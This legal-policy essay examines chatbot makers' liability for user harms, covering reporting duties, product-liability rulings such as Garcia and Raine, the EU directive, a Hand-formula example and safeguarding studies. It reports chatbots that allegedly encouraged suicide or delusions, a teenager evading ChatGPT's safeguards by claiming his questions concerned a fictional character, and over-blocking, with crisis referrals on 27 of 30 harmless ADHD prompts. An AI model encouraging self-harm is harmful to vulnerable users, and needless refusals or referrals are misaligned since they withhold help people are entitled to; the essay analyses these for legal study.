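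Suppose that 900 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users are planning an attack, and that software identifies 90% of them and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others. It would flag 810 dangerous people and about 900,000 harmless ones, including novelists, worried relatives and teenagers showing off. If human reviewers then cleared 99% of the harmless users and none of the dangerous ones, the police would receive about 9,000 false reports and 810 real ones. The numbers are invented, but a real system would also produce many more false reports than real ones.

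A false report can send armed officers to the home of someone who is mentally ill and frightened, or give a teenager a police record because of a story. Officers who receive thousands of useless reports may also start to ignore them.

In *Tarasoff*, psychiatrists raised a similar objection, that they could not reliably predict violence. The court answered that a therapist need only use reasonable skill, and that saving lives justified some unnecessary warnings. That answer is harder to apply to a chatbot company, which deals with many more people than a therapist does and knows most of them less well.

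Reports from victims like Doe create less of this problem. They are far fewer than software flags, and the sender often knows the user. Some will be malicious, since a stalker could report his victim to get her banned. But the company can check a report against the user's account before acting, and suspending an account for a few days does much less harm than sending the police to the wrong house.

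### Privacy and people who need help

People tell chatbots things they would not tell a friend, and many would object to a company's employees reading those conversations. OpenAI already accepts that privacy must sometimes be limited. Michigan Public (2026) reports that, after the April lawsuits, the company said it notifies law enforcement when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". So the dispute is partly about where to set the threshold and whether a court may second-guess the company's judgement.

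A threshold that requires an "imminent" threat is hard to meet. Van Rootselaar attacked eight months after OpenAI banned her first account, and in June even an honest reviewer might have considered her threat credible but not imminent. A lower threshold would catch more people like her but also cause more false alarms. It is also uncertain whether the police could have prevented the shooting if OpenAI had called them in June.

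Privacy law probably does not fully excuse a company for staying silent. The federal Stored Communications Act restricts when some online services may disclose their users' messages. Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT, though she was ruling on what to unseal, not on disclosure to the police. Where the Act does apply, it permits but does not require a service to tell the authorities about an emergency that threatens death or serious injury.

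The harm to people who want help is harder to measure. A man frightened by his own thoughts of hurting his family may ask a chatbot what to do. If he expects it to report him, he may say nothing and never hear that he should see a doctor. Justice Clark made much the same objection in his *Tarasoff* dissent, warning that patients would avoid treatment or hide their violent thoughts and that violence might increase as a result.

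There is some evidence for his view. The economist Griffin Edwards compared American states in a 2014 study and estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn had raised homicide rates by about 5%. The estimate is uncertain because it is hard to separate the effects of a law from other differences between states. It also concerns therapists, and a chatbot that encourages someone's delusions is not giving him treatment that a warning would interrupt.

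These concerns count most against a duty to monitor everyone and report anything alarming, and much less against a duty to read a credible report from a victim, check the account and suspend it if the report is true. The second duty would have covered Doe but not the people of Tumbler Ridge. In that case OpenAI did suspend the account, and the plaintiffs say it should have done more.

A court could require more of a company whose employees have read the conversations and concluded that someone is likely to be killed. Calling the police on the basis of their judgement would cause far fewer false alarms than calling on the basis of a software flag. But such a rule would give companies another reason to avoid learning about threats. To prevent that, the court would also have to ask what a reasonable company would have reviewed, which reopens part of the argument about monitoring.

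## Product liability when a safety feature was left out

A person attacked by a chatbot user may find it easier to sue over the product than over the company's failure to stop the attacker. Strict product liability does not require a special relationship or proof that the company knew anything about the user. California and Florida allow bystanders to bring these claims if the maker could have foreseen injuries to people like them. Suzanne Adams's estate can therefore sue over ChatGPT's design even though her son was the user.

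Strict liability applies only to products. If a chatbot is a service, the injured person has to rely mainly on negligence, which means proving that the company was careless. OpenAI's filings in California describe ChatGPT as "a software-based service", according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

### Product or service in *Garcia*

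The best-known ruling on this question came in a lawsuit over the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old Character.AI user. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which runs the app, along with its two founders and Google. The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service. Judge Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida addressed this argument in her *Order* (2025), issued in May.

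Conway started from the usual rule that ideas, words and images are not products. A federal appeals court had applied that rule to the ideas in video games, films and internet material that allegedly led a young man to kill. But a Florida trial court had treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product in a case where a Lyft driver hit someone, because the injured person blamed the app for distracting the driver and did not object to any idea in it.

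In her complaint, Garcia objected to what the characters said about sex and suicide. She also alleged that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content, lacked reporting mechanisms and gave its characters human mannerisms. Conway held that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

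A chatbot company with no reporting mechanism may receive few reports of dangerous outputs, and it can then say it had little warning. If a court treats the missing mechanism as a design defect, the company's lack of knowledge is no defence.

Conway held that the app was a product for some claims, and she was "not prepared" to decide at that stage that the outputs were speech. She left open whether any feature of the app was defective and whether a defect caused Sewell's death. Garcia's lawyers overstated the ruling in Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), where they announced that the language model behind the app was a product and that its outputs were not protected speech. An article on Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' commentary, understated the ruling by describing the product question as still open.

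Conway also left later judges with the difficult task of separating a chatbot's design from its words. The content on a social network comes mostly from its users, but a chatbot's replies come from a model that the company chose and configured, so a plaintiff can argue that every dangerous reply results from the design. If courts fully accepted that argument, the rule about ideas and words would cover very little.

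A claim about a missing safety control mostly avoids the problem of treating words as a defective product, because a jury can decide whether an app should interrupt a conversation about suicide without calling any particular sentence defective. A claim about bad advice is harder to separate from the words. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT designed a schedule for her to stop the medicine that was keeping her alive (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). OpenAI could compare the schedule to a mistake in a medical book, and courts have generally not treated such mistakes as product defects. The parents would do better to argue that ChatGPT should not produce schedules for stopping such medicines at all.

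No other court has to follow *Garcia*, and judges disagree about similar software. In 2023 one California trial judge found Facebook closer to a service than a product, while a federal judge there examined several social networks feature by feature and let some claims proceed. In *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl of Los Angeles County Superior Court ruled that social media platforms were not products but allowed negligence claims against them. A plaintiff who loses on strict liability may therefore still have a case in negligence, where a user report matters more.

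### Two tests of a defective design

Even if a chatbot counts as a product, the plaintiff must show that it was defective. California lets a plaintiff prove a design defect under either of two tests.

Under the consumer expectation test, a product is defective if it was less safe than ordinary consumers would expect, as long as the person using it did so as intended or in some other way the maker could reasonably have foreseen. The hypothetical Nomi user, hurt in March 2025 while using the default settings, has a good argument under this test because jurors do not need an engineer's testimony to know that a companion app should not encourage suicide.

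The consumer expectations test is less suitable for technical disputes. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), which concerned a car's behaviour in a crash, the California Supreme Court limited the test to cases in which people know from everyday experience what minimum safety to expect. Ordinary users probably have no settled idea of how well a chatbot should recognise a suicidal person who claims to be writing a novel.

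Public complaints may hurt the plaintiff under the consumer expectations test, since people expect less of a product once they have read about its failures. It would be strange for a company to face less liability because its chatbot was widely known to be dangerous, so judges have reason to resist that result. In any case, a few posts on a Discord server would not change what ordinary consumers expect.

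The other test, which lawyers usually call risk-utility, weighs the design's risks against its benefits. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the plaintiff must first show that the design caused the injury. The company must then prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. The jury can consider how serious and likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what disadvantages it would have had for the product and its users.

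California is unusual in putting that burden on the company. Many other states require the plaintiff to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed. The Florida Supreme Court, however, kept the consumer expectation test in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015) and treated evidence of a safer alternative as helpful but not essential.

### The control the user asked for

Nowatzki's ticket to Nomi gives a plaintiff two possible alternative designs, the hard stop and the crisis-line message. Either one would have to be feasible when the company supplied the chatbot, reduce the risk of this kind of injury, and leave the product worth using.

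The crisis-line message is clearly feasible and takes very little away from a companion app, while the hard stop is more likely to prevent an injury but has larger disadvantages. A plaintiff is not limited to the features a user requested and can propose something in between, such as a control that blocks encouragement and descriptions of methods but lets the conversation continue.

The ticket proves very little of this by itself. Nowatzki is a podcaster, and a jury would want an engineer to explain how the control would work and how often it would interrupt harmless conversations. But the ticket can make the engineer's evidence more persuasive. Companies often argue that an expert hired for a lawsuit designed the perfect safeguard only after learning how the accident happened. That argument is harder to make when a customer requested the feature weeks before the injury.

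A company might answer that nobody can redesign a language model that precisely. An article in National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote in April 2025 that "we have no idea, at a specific or precise level, why" a generative system makes the choices it does. The article suggests that the usual analysis of alternative designs may not fit such systems.

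This is a reasonable point about attempts to change the model itself, but it is much weaker against a control that works outside the model, such as a separate program that scans messages for signs of suicidal intent and displays a phone number. The company can stop the app from displaying a sentence without understanding why the model wrote it. The separate program will still make mistakes, and its error rate affects whether the alternative design is reasonable.

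The rest of a strict liability design claim does not depend on the complaint, because the default companion would have been just as dangerous if nobody had complained. If this were the only claim left at trial, the company could ask the judge to exclude evidence of the support specialist's refusal, because it mainly shows the company's attitude and might make jurors want to punish the company. Plaintiffs who also bring a negligence claim usually avoid this problem.

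### The safeguard in *Raine v. OpenAI*

Sometimes the alternative design is one that the company allegedly removed. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. According to MLex's *Artificial Intelligence*, they allege defective design and failure to warn, under both strict liability and negligence, as well as wrongful death and unfair competition.

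The Raines allege that before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI removed safety protocols that automatically ended conversations when a monitoring system detected suicidal thoughts or planning. They also allege that OpenAI told the model to assume users had good intentions, which made it less likely to recognise a crisis. According to the Raines, the monitoring system flagged Adam's messages many times and the company did nothing.

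If the first allegation is true, OpenAI will find it very hard to argue that a hard stop was not feasible. It would have to defend the removal on other grounds, for example by showing that ending conversations abruptly left distressed people worse off. The flags matter a great deal to the negligence claim but less to the strict liability claim, because a chatbot without a hard stop is equally dangerous whether or not a computer recorded the danger. Neither claim depends on anyone having written to OpenAI about Adam.

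OpenAI denies responsibility. It says ChatGPT directed Adam more than 100 times to crisis resources and trusted people, and that he had been suicidal for years before he used it. It also says he got around its safeguards by pretending his questions were about a character, and that he broke the terms of use, which prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm.

The 100 referrals suggest that a crisis-line message may not be enough. ChatGPT already had something like the cheaper of Nowatzki's two controls, and Adam still died. The referrals help OpenAI show that it did not ignore the danger, but they also strengthen the argument for a control that does more than give advice. A system that has given a user 100 referrals for mentioning suicide has had plenty of chances to end the conversation or alert someone.

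A teenager's claim to be asking about a fictional character does not fully excuse OpenAI. Under product liability law, makers should design for reasonably foreseeable misuse, and OpenAI could foresee that some teenagers would invent an excuse when a chatbot refused them. The terms of use are also a weak defense, since many suicidal people will ignore a rule against using the product for suicide.

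### Failure to warn

A product with an acceptable design can still be defective if it lacks an adequate warning. In California, a strict liability claim for failure to warn requires that the risk was known or knowable from the best scientific knowledge available when the company supplied the product. Unlike in a negligence case, the company cannot defend itself by arguing that a reasonable competitor would also have given no warning.

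A user's complaint can help prove that the company knew of the risk, but a plaintiff with good scientific evidence may not need one. Complaints are most useful when users notice a danger before researchers do, as may have happened with chatbots that send harmful messages while the user is away.

The plaintiff must also show that a warning would have made a difference. In *Garcia*, the defendants said that the mother had not described any habit of reading warnings or restricting her son Sewell's use of technology. Judge Conway knew of no authority that required those details at the pleading stage, and found it enough that Garcia said she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known of its dangers.

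This argument is strong for parents because they can act on a warning even when the child would ignore it. It is much weaker for people who already know about the danger. Under the Florida cases that Conway cited, a missing warning does not count as the cause of an injury if the plaintiff already knew of the risk. If Nowatzki had later come to harm through Nomi, the ticket would have proved that both he and the company knew about the danger.

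Warnings do little to protect third parties. Suzanne Adams might never have seen a warning in her son's ChatGPT account, and a general notice about delusions was unlikely to calm him when he believed she was trying to kill him. Her estate's design claim is more promising than a claim based on inadequate warnings.

### Safety features added after an injury

If a company adds the missing safety feature after someone gets hurt, American courts often keep evidence of the change from the jury, even though it can look like an admission to an outsider.

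Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence covers measures taken after an injury that would have made it less likely. A plaintiff cannot use these measures to prove negligence, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning. The main reason is that companies might delay repairs if plaintiffs could use them as proof of fault. A judge can still admit the evidence for another purpose, such as showing that a precaution was feasible when the company disputes it.

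California's rule, section 1151 of its Evidence Code, excludes evidence of later safety measures only when the plaintiff offers it to prove "negligence or culpable conduct". In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court held that the exclusion does not apply to strict liability claims. The plaintiff blamed an accident on a vehicle's aluminium gearbox, and the manufacturer had later switched to a stronger metal. The court allowed the jury to hear about the change. It thought a mass producer was unlikely to leave a dangerous part in place, and risk many more injuries and lawsuits, just to keep evidence out of one case.

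That reasoning suits a chatbot company with millions of users. It may suit a very small developer less well, because one lawsuit could ruin it and it might hesitate to change anything while the case is pending.

The difference could affect the lawsuits over Adams's killing. Her estate is suing in California state court, and her son's estate is suing in federal court. Federal courts generally apply Rule 407 even when the underlying claim comes from state law. If OpenAI added a safeguard for delusional users after August 2025, Adams's estate could probably use it to help prove a design defect, but her son's estate could not unless OpenAI denied that the safeguard had been feasible.

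How both rules apply depends on the date of the injury. OpenAI rolled back its overly agreeable GPT-4o update in April 2025, two weeks after Adam Raine died but more than three months before Soelberg killed his mother. Neither rule therefore excludes evidence of the rollback in the Adams and Soelberg estates' cases, though it counts as a later measure in the Raines' case.

Glimpse AI made a core update to Nomi after Ciriello's tests. In a California court, the user hurt in March 2025 could offer that update as evidence that a safer Nomi had been possible, but only for a strict liability claim. If the user also claimed negligence, the judge could tell jurors to ignore the update when deciding whether the company had been careless. Jurors may find that instruction hard to follow.

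### The coordinated ChatGPT cases

Most of these arguments are now before one court. In November 2025 the plaintiffs in seven lawsuits against OpenAI asked California's courts to coordinate their cases with an eighth, *Raine*, so that one judge would make the pretrial decisions in all of them. Judge Stephen Murphy agreed in San Francisco County Superior Court's *Order Re Petition for Coordination* (2026). By then the group had grown to twelve cases, and the additions included the suit by Adams's estate. The coordinated cases are officially titled ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, JCCP 5431. Mealey's *California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the first batch had ten cases when California's Judicial Council approved the arrangement in March.

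The plaintiffs in the original eight cases allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT without reasonable testing or safeguards and did not warn people about its risks. They object in particular to its memory for intimate details, its human-like expressions of empathy, its tendency to agree with users and its constant availability. These are features, so the plaintiffs appear to have written their claims to fit *Garcia*. Five of the eight cases concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The other three plaintiffs are suing over their own injuries and may face the objection Volokh raised against Jane Doe, that product liability generally requires physical harm.

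OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines and Adams's estate opposed it, possibly because it would delay their cases. Murphy's order paused every case until a coordination judge took over and barred OpenAI and the plaintiffs from litigating challenges to the complaints in the meantime. Families whose cases were further along had more to lose from a delay.

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled in the coordinated cases on whether ChatGPT is a product. A ruling by the coordination judge would apply to all of them. An appeal could have a much wider effect, because published decisions of the California Court of Appeal bind every trial court in the state, including those hearing claims against much smaller companies.

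No court appears to have found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury so far. According to the Mondaq article, courts have not adopted a general theory of duty or defect for these cases, and the court in *Raine* has not resolved duty, defect or causation. Plaintiffs' successes have come at the pleading stage or in settlements.

### Character.AI's settlement and bankruptcy

In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle *Garcia*, which could have been the first case of this kind to reach a jury, along with several other families' lawsuits. They did not disclose the terms, and the court filings contained no admission of liability (Fortune, 2026). Conway dismissed *Garcia* that month while the parties finished the agreement, according to OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits*.

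A company may settle even if it expects to win. In *USA Trends and Developments* (Ulmer, Phillips and Walton, 2026), three lawyers at BakerHostetler point out that defendants may eventually win on the law but still face extensive discovery into their design decisions and internal testing first. Unpredictable jury awards can also push them to settle. A company that has ignored user reports may worry most about discovery.

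Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". Besides facing lawsuits, the company was losing $8–9 million a month by August, and its revenue had never come close to covering the cost of running its models, according to figures in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026).

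When a company files for bankruptcy, an automatic stay halts lawsuits against it, including those brought by injured people. Drazen (2026) observes in *Liability, Insurance, and the Automatic Stay* that the injury is the same, but the claimant now depends on a different court with different priorities. The stay can take effect before a judge has ruled on anything. When Lovo, a small AI voice company in California, filed for bankruptcy in 2026, the judge in a suit by two voice actors postponed a hearing on whether their claims could proceed (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Berkeley-based AI company Lovo files for bankruptcy*, 2026).

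If the developer goes bankrupt, the claimant has to file a claim in the bankruptcy by a deadline. Lenders with security over the company's assets are paid first, followed by the costs of the bankruptcy and certain debts given priority by law. Injured people usually share whatever remains with suppliers and other ordinary creditors. Someone who agreed to a settlement but never received the money is generally treated as an ordinary creditor too.

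Character.AI's creditors may not have much to share. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports debts of more than $50 million, and the total could be much higher because bankruptcy petitions give debts in broad ranges. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction for the app with a bid worth over $32 million, and Disney bid $20 million for a licence and some other assets (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026)). Only $24.7 million of the larger bid is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The court is due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

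The company wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). If the court agrees, people hurt before the sale will generally have to seek compensation from the sale proceeds, not from the new owner. People hurt after the sale could sue the new owner over the chatbot it was supplying at the time. Given the publicity, the new owner could hardly claim it didn't know the risks, and any complaint records it acquired with the platform would further weaken its position.

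A claimant may recover more from a bankrupt company's insurer or from other defendants than from the company's own assets. A bankruptcy court can let an injury case continue so the claimant can collect from the insurer. The bankruptcy stay on lawsuits also does not usually protect people and companies that have not filed for bankruptcy. Families suing the Texas summer camp Camp Mystic asked a bankruptcy court to confirm this so they could sue its individual owners, The Texas Lawbook reports.

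In *Garcia*, Conway allowed a claim that Google, a much richer company than Character Technologies, had supplied a component of the product, and another that it had aided and abetted Character Technologies. The aiding claim required actual knowledge, so it was not enough that Google should have known. Garcia alleged that Google's employees had studied the dangers of LaMDA, a chatbot model that Character Technologies' founders had worked on there, and that Google had earlier refused to release it, citing its safety and fairness policies. Conway found that, if the allegations were true, these internal reports could support an inference that Google knew the product was defective.

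A person hurt by Nomi might have no large company like Google to sue. A small developer with few assets and little insurance can lose only what it has, so it has less financial reason to act on user reports. Even someone with a strong claim and excellent evidence that the developer was warned may recover very little from such a company.

### The European directive

European Union legislation has settled much of what American courts are still debating. The new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, defines software as a product. Its recitals mention AI systems and explain that software counts whether people install it or use it over the internet. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and each member state must write it into national law. Older products remain under the 1985 directive.

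A chatbot that launched years ago can come under the new rules if a software update substantially modifies it. According to the recitals, the modified chatbot counts as a new product from the day of the update. A new underlying model would probably qualify as a substantial modification, but a minor correction would not.

A product is defective under the directive if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. This resembles the consumer expectation test, but courts must consider all the circumstances, including:

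- the product's design, presentation and instructions;
- its reasonably foreseeable use;
- the effect of any ability to keep learning after its release;
- the needs of the people it is meant for;
- product safety requirements, and any recall or other safety intervention;
- the state of the product when it left the maker's control, if the maker kept control after release.

Under the directive, a maker can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. It loses that defence if the defect comes from a lack of software updates that were needed to keep the product safe and were within its control. A company that runs its own chatbot, receives a credible report and does not change the software is close to that situation. The directive does not order the company to update the chatbot, but the company is liable if the missing update makes the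 product defective and someone gets hurt.

The directive also has a weaker version of the American rules on later repairs. A court may not find a product defective merely because the maker has since released a better version or an update, but the provision does not stop a claimant from using the update as one piece of evidence among others.

A European claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but gets more help than one in the United States. Once the claimant presents enough to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence while protecting trade secrets. Support tickets and internal test results would be obvious requests. European claimants have traditionally had far less access to an opponent's documents than American claimants have.

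The court must presume that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. When technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, a claimant can also obtain a presumption of either by showing that it is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. A company that never recorded complaints may also avoid the presumption for failing to disclose them, since it only has to disclose evidence it has.

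Damage under the directive can include medically recognised harm to psychological health, which would help people like Hebert who say a chatbot made them ill without injuring them physically. Contract terms cannot limit liability under the directive, so Nomi's US$100 cap would not apply.

The recitals exclude information from the definition of a product, so a developer may still argue that a harmful reply is only information, much as American defendants argue that it is only words. A claimant can answer, as in *Garcia*, that the defect is the missing safety feature. Developers can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict that defence. If a developer keeps control of its software, the relevant period lasts until that control ends. A user report describing the defect during that period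 would make the defence very hard to use.

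## Judging whether refusing a safety control was reasonable

A company that owes its users a duty of care does not have to build every safety control they request. Whether it was careless to refuse one usually depends on how the cost of the control compares with the harm it would probably have prevented.

### The Hand formula

The best-known way to make this comparison comes from a case about a barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, carrying flour for the US government, broke loose in New York Harbor after a tug's crew adjusted some mooring lines. It drifted into a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in its hull, and it sank. The barge's attendant had been away for 21 hours. If he had been aboard, he could have called for help in time to pump out the water.

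In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand of the federal appeals court in New York wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

The wartime harbour was crowded and tugs were constantly moving barges, so Hand thought it fair to expect the barge's owner to keep someone aboard during working hours.

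Few precautions remove a risk completely, so the Hand formula should weigh the burden of a precaution against only the harm it would prevent. The risk-utility test for a defective product weighs similar things, but the Hand formula concerns the company's conduct. A user report can therefore change the result by changing how likely the company should have thought the harm was.

### A worked example

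Every number in this example is invented. A companion app has 100,000 users, and its developer is considering a crisis-line message and a hard stop, the two controls that Nowatzki requested from Nomi. A serious injury to a user whom the chatbot has encouraged towards suicide counts as a $5 million loss.

The crisis-line message costs $30,000 a year, including a small allowance for annoying people who do not need it, and would prevent one in ten of these injuries. The hard stop would prevent half of them. Its software also costs $30,000 a year, but the hard stop wrongly ends 20,000 conversations with people such as novelists, students and bereaved relatives. These users lose something they value, so their loss belongs in B even though the company does not pay for it. If each wrongly ended conversation costs its user $5, the hard stop's total burden is $130,000.

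Before anyone complains, the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its chatbot has a general tendency to encourage suicidal users. If it does, the chance of a serious injury is 20% a year, and otherwise it is negligible. P is therefore 10% of 20%, or 2%.

Suppose the developer then receives a detailed, credible report that is nine times as likely if the tendency is real. Under Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability, the developer multiplies its original odds of 1 to 9 by nine. The odds become even, and P rises to 10%. A second report of the same quality from an unconnected user would raise the odds to 9 to 1 and P to 18%. If the developer had instead received only a vague remark, perhaps one and a half times as likely if the tendency is real, P would have risen to about 3%.

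| What the developer has received | P | Yearly harm the message would prevent | Yearly harm the hard stop would prevent | Highest cost per wrongly ended conversation at which the hard stop is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reports | 2% | $10,000 | $50,000 | $1 |
| One vague remark | 3% | $14,000 | $71,000 | $2 |
| One credible report | 10% | $50,000 | $250,000 | $11 |
| Two independent credible reports | 18% | $90,000 | $450,000 | $21 |

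With no reports, the developer can reasonably refuse both controls. After one credible report, refusing the message is careless because the message costs $30,000 and would prevent $50,000 of harm. Refusing the hard stop is also careless if a wrongly ended conversation costs its user $5, but reasonable if it costs $15. After the second report, refusing the hard stop would be careless even at $15.

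A third report would change much less, because the developer would already be fairly sure that the problem exists. Reports are also weaker evidence if they are not independent, as with Nowatzki's two tests.

Adding the message would help the developer defend refusing the hard stop. If the hard stop prevents every injury that the message would have prevented, adding it to an app that already shows the message brings only $200,000 of extra benefit after one credible report. The hard stop is then worth adding only if each wrongly ended conversation costs no more than $8.50, down from $11 without the message.

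### Where the formula breaks down

These results depend on numbers that nobody has. Suppose that one wrongly ended conversation in 450,000 leads to a $5 million injury, perhaps because the chatbot had been calming someone who then felt abandoned. The average cost would be about $11 per conversation, enough to cancel the hard stop's advantage after one credible report. This app would cause such an injury about once every 23 years, so its developer could not estimate the rate from its own records.

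The dollar value assigned to an injury is also debatable. If L were $20 million instead of $5 million, the message would be worth adding before anyone complained. US government agencies put a dollar value on preventing a death when they write safety rules, but many people find it offensive for a company to do the same with its own customers. The formula also adds together the losses of different people, so a small inconvenience to thousands of users can outweigh one death.

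Courts rarely put numbers into the Hand formula. Under California's standard instruction, jurors consider what a reasonably careful person would have done, without using a formula. Hand himself wrote two years after *Carroll Towing* that the formula's quantities were hardly ever open to numerical estimate. The formula is more useful for listing what the lawyers should argue about and seeing which missing fact matters most.

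### How well chatbots recognise people at risk

OpenAI has published some of the missing rates. Besides the 0.15% of weekly users whose conversations explicitly indicate possible suicidal planning or intent, *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At those rates, an app with 100,000 weekly users would have about 150 people in the first group and 70 in the second every week. A companion app that attracts lonely people might have more. To estimate P, a company needs to know how many users may be in danger, how often its chatbot makes things worse, and how often an injury follows.

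A control has to distinguish these people from other users. OpenAI acknowledges that it must tolerate some false alarms to detect a useful share of dangerous conversations. In *Helping people when they need it most*, the company also admits that it sometimes failed to block content because its classifier, the software that rates messages for danger, underestimated how serious the content was. A more sensitive setting would miss fewer of these messages but interrupt more harmless conversations.

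People in distress often do not say so plainly. In *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) reported how six models handled hints of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse in more than 7,400 conversations. The user asked for help with ordinary tasks, such as answering a friend's message or cooking with pasta and an egg. Five worrying remarks either came together in the 21st message or were spread out, with about one every five messages. Experienced mental health support workers set the minimum acceptable reply for each scenario, from gently suggesting support to putting the task aside.

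GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 and Llama 4 Maverick met that standard in 26–59% of conversations when the remarks came together, but in only 3–6% when they were spread out. Claude Opus 5's rate fell from 97% to 87%, and Claude Sonnet 5's from 68% to 59%. When the remarks were spread out, GPT-5.5 still suggested some kind of support in 71% of conversations, but usually less firmly than the support workers wanted.

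Claude models did best, and another Claude model graded the replies, which might worry a reader. However, one of the researchers graded 80 replies without knowing how the remarks had been presented, and closely agreed with the model's grades. The researchers also tested the models without the system prompts and separate safety software that consumer apps add, which is a bigger problem for a court. The scoring did not penalise overreacting either, so a model that urged every tired student to call a doctor would have done well in many scenarios. A court would therefore also want to know how often each model intervened needlessly.

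None of the remarks explicitly mentioned a crisis, so a hard stop triggered by explicit talk of suicide would probably have missed all of these users. It would have caught Nowatzki's conversation, because he asked directly about killing himself. The number of injuries a hard stop prevents therefore depends on how many people at risk talk explicitly about suicide.

Mental health professionals also miss many people at risk of suicide. Peart and colleagues cite research on 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. Staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk at their last contact. A jury can't reasonably expect software to identify everyone at risk, but it can expect a chatbot not to encourage suicide when someone has asked about it.

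OpenAI has tried to improve detection with "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use later. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), a set of updates that included the summaries improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and 16% for harm to others. OpenAI does not give the starting rates, which makes it hard to tell how many failures remain. Peart and colleagues still got poor results when they tested GPT-5.5 after this announcement, but OpenAI had concentrated on acute danger, and the researchers' tests bypassed the ChatGPT app.

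The same announcement has some evidence about B. In OpenAI's tests of everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies made with the summaries and without them. If that is right, some controls make the chatbot almost no worse for ordinary users.

### Crisis referrals in ChatGPT for Teens

A company can also add a control that works badly. In August 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of extra protections for users aged 13 to 17. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American nonprofit Common Sense Media, ran more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. Three psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of its 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource.

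The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports that 33% of replies to those 201 prompts named a crisis line before the launch and 23% did afterwards. The share fell from 88% to 77% for prompts about suicide and self-harm, and from 63% to 3% for prompts about depression. But replies encouraged the teenager to involve a trusted adult 94% of the time, up from 87%, and replies about drugs and alcohol named a crisis line far more often. The testers also found that ChatGPT generally did not provide methods of self-harm, which would have been a more serious failure than omitting a crisis line.

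Parental alerts performed worse. OpenAI had promised in *ChatGPT for Teens* to notify linked parents "in limited high-risk situations". Testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent and explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour, but no parent account received an alert. Accounts that testers had used for weeks produced four alerts in total. OpenAI told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and updated a help page to say so. The institute replied that some of its accounts had been linked for longer.

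The Youth AI Safety Institute tested the two versions at different times, so a change in the underlying model could explain some of the differences. It also did not measure how consistently its testers scored the replies. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) discloses that the institute's funders include companies whose products it evaluates. Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the findings and said the tests did not reflect how its safeguards work.

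The assessment also counts as a tester report, because the institute sent OpenAI a draft before publication. If a teenager is later hurt after ChatGPT fails to mention a crisis line, OpenAI can argue that the assessment was wrong, but not that it never received the draft. A company that has a safety control is still responsible for checking that it works after an update.

### What over-blocking costs

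There are far fewer measurements of the harm that blunt controls cause. In the ChatGPT for Teens tests, the experts thought none of 30 prompts about ADHD needed a crisis resource, but ChatGPT provided one for 27 of them. The institute worries that teenagers who see many unnecessary referrals will stop reading them. This is plausible, but the institute did not test it. An unnecessary phone number is still much less disruptive than ending the conversation.

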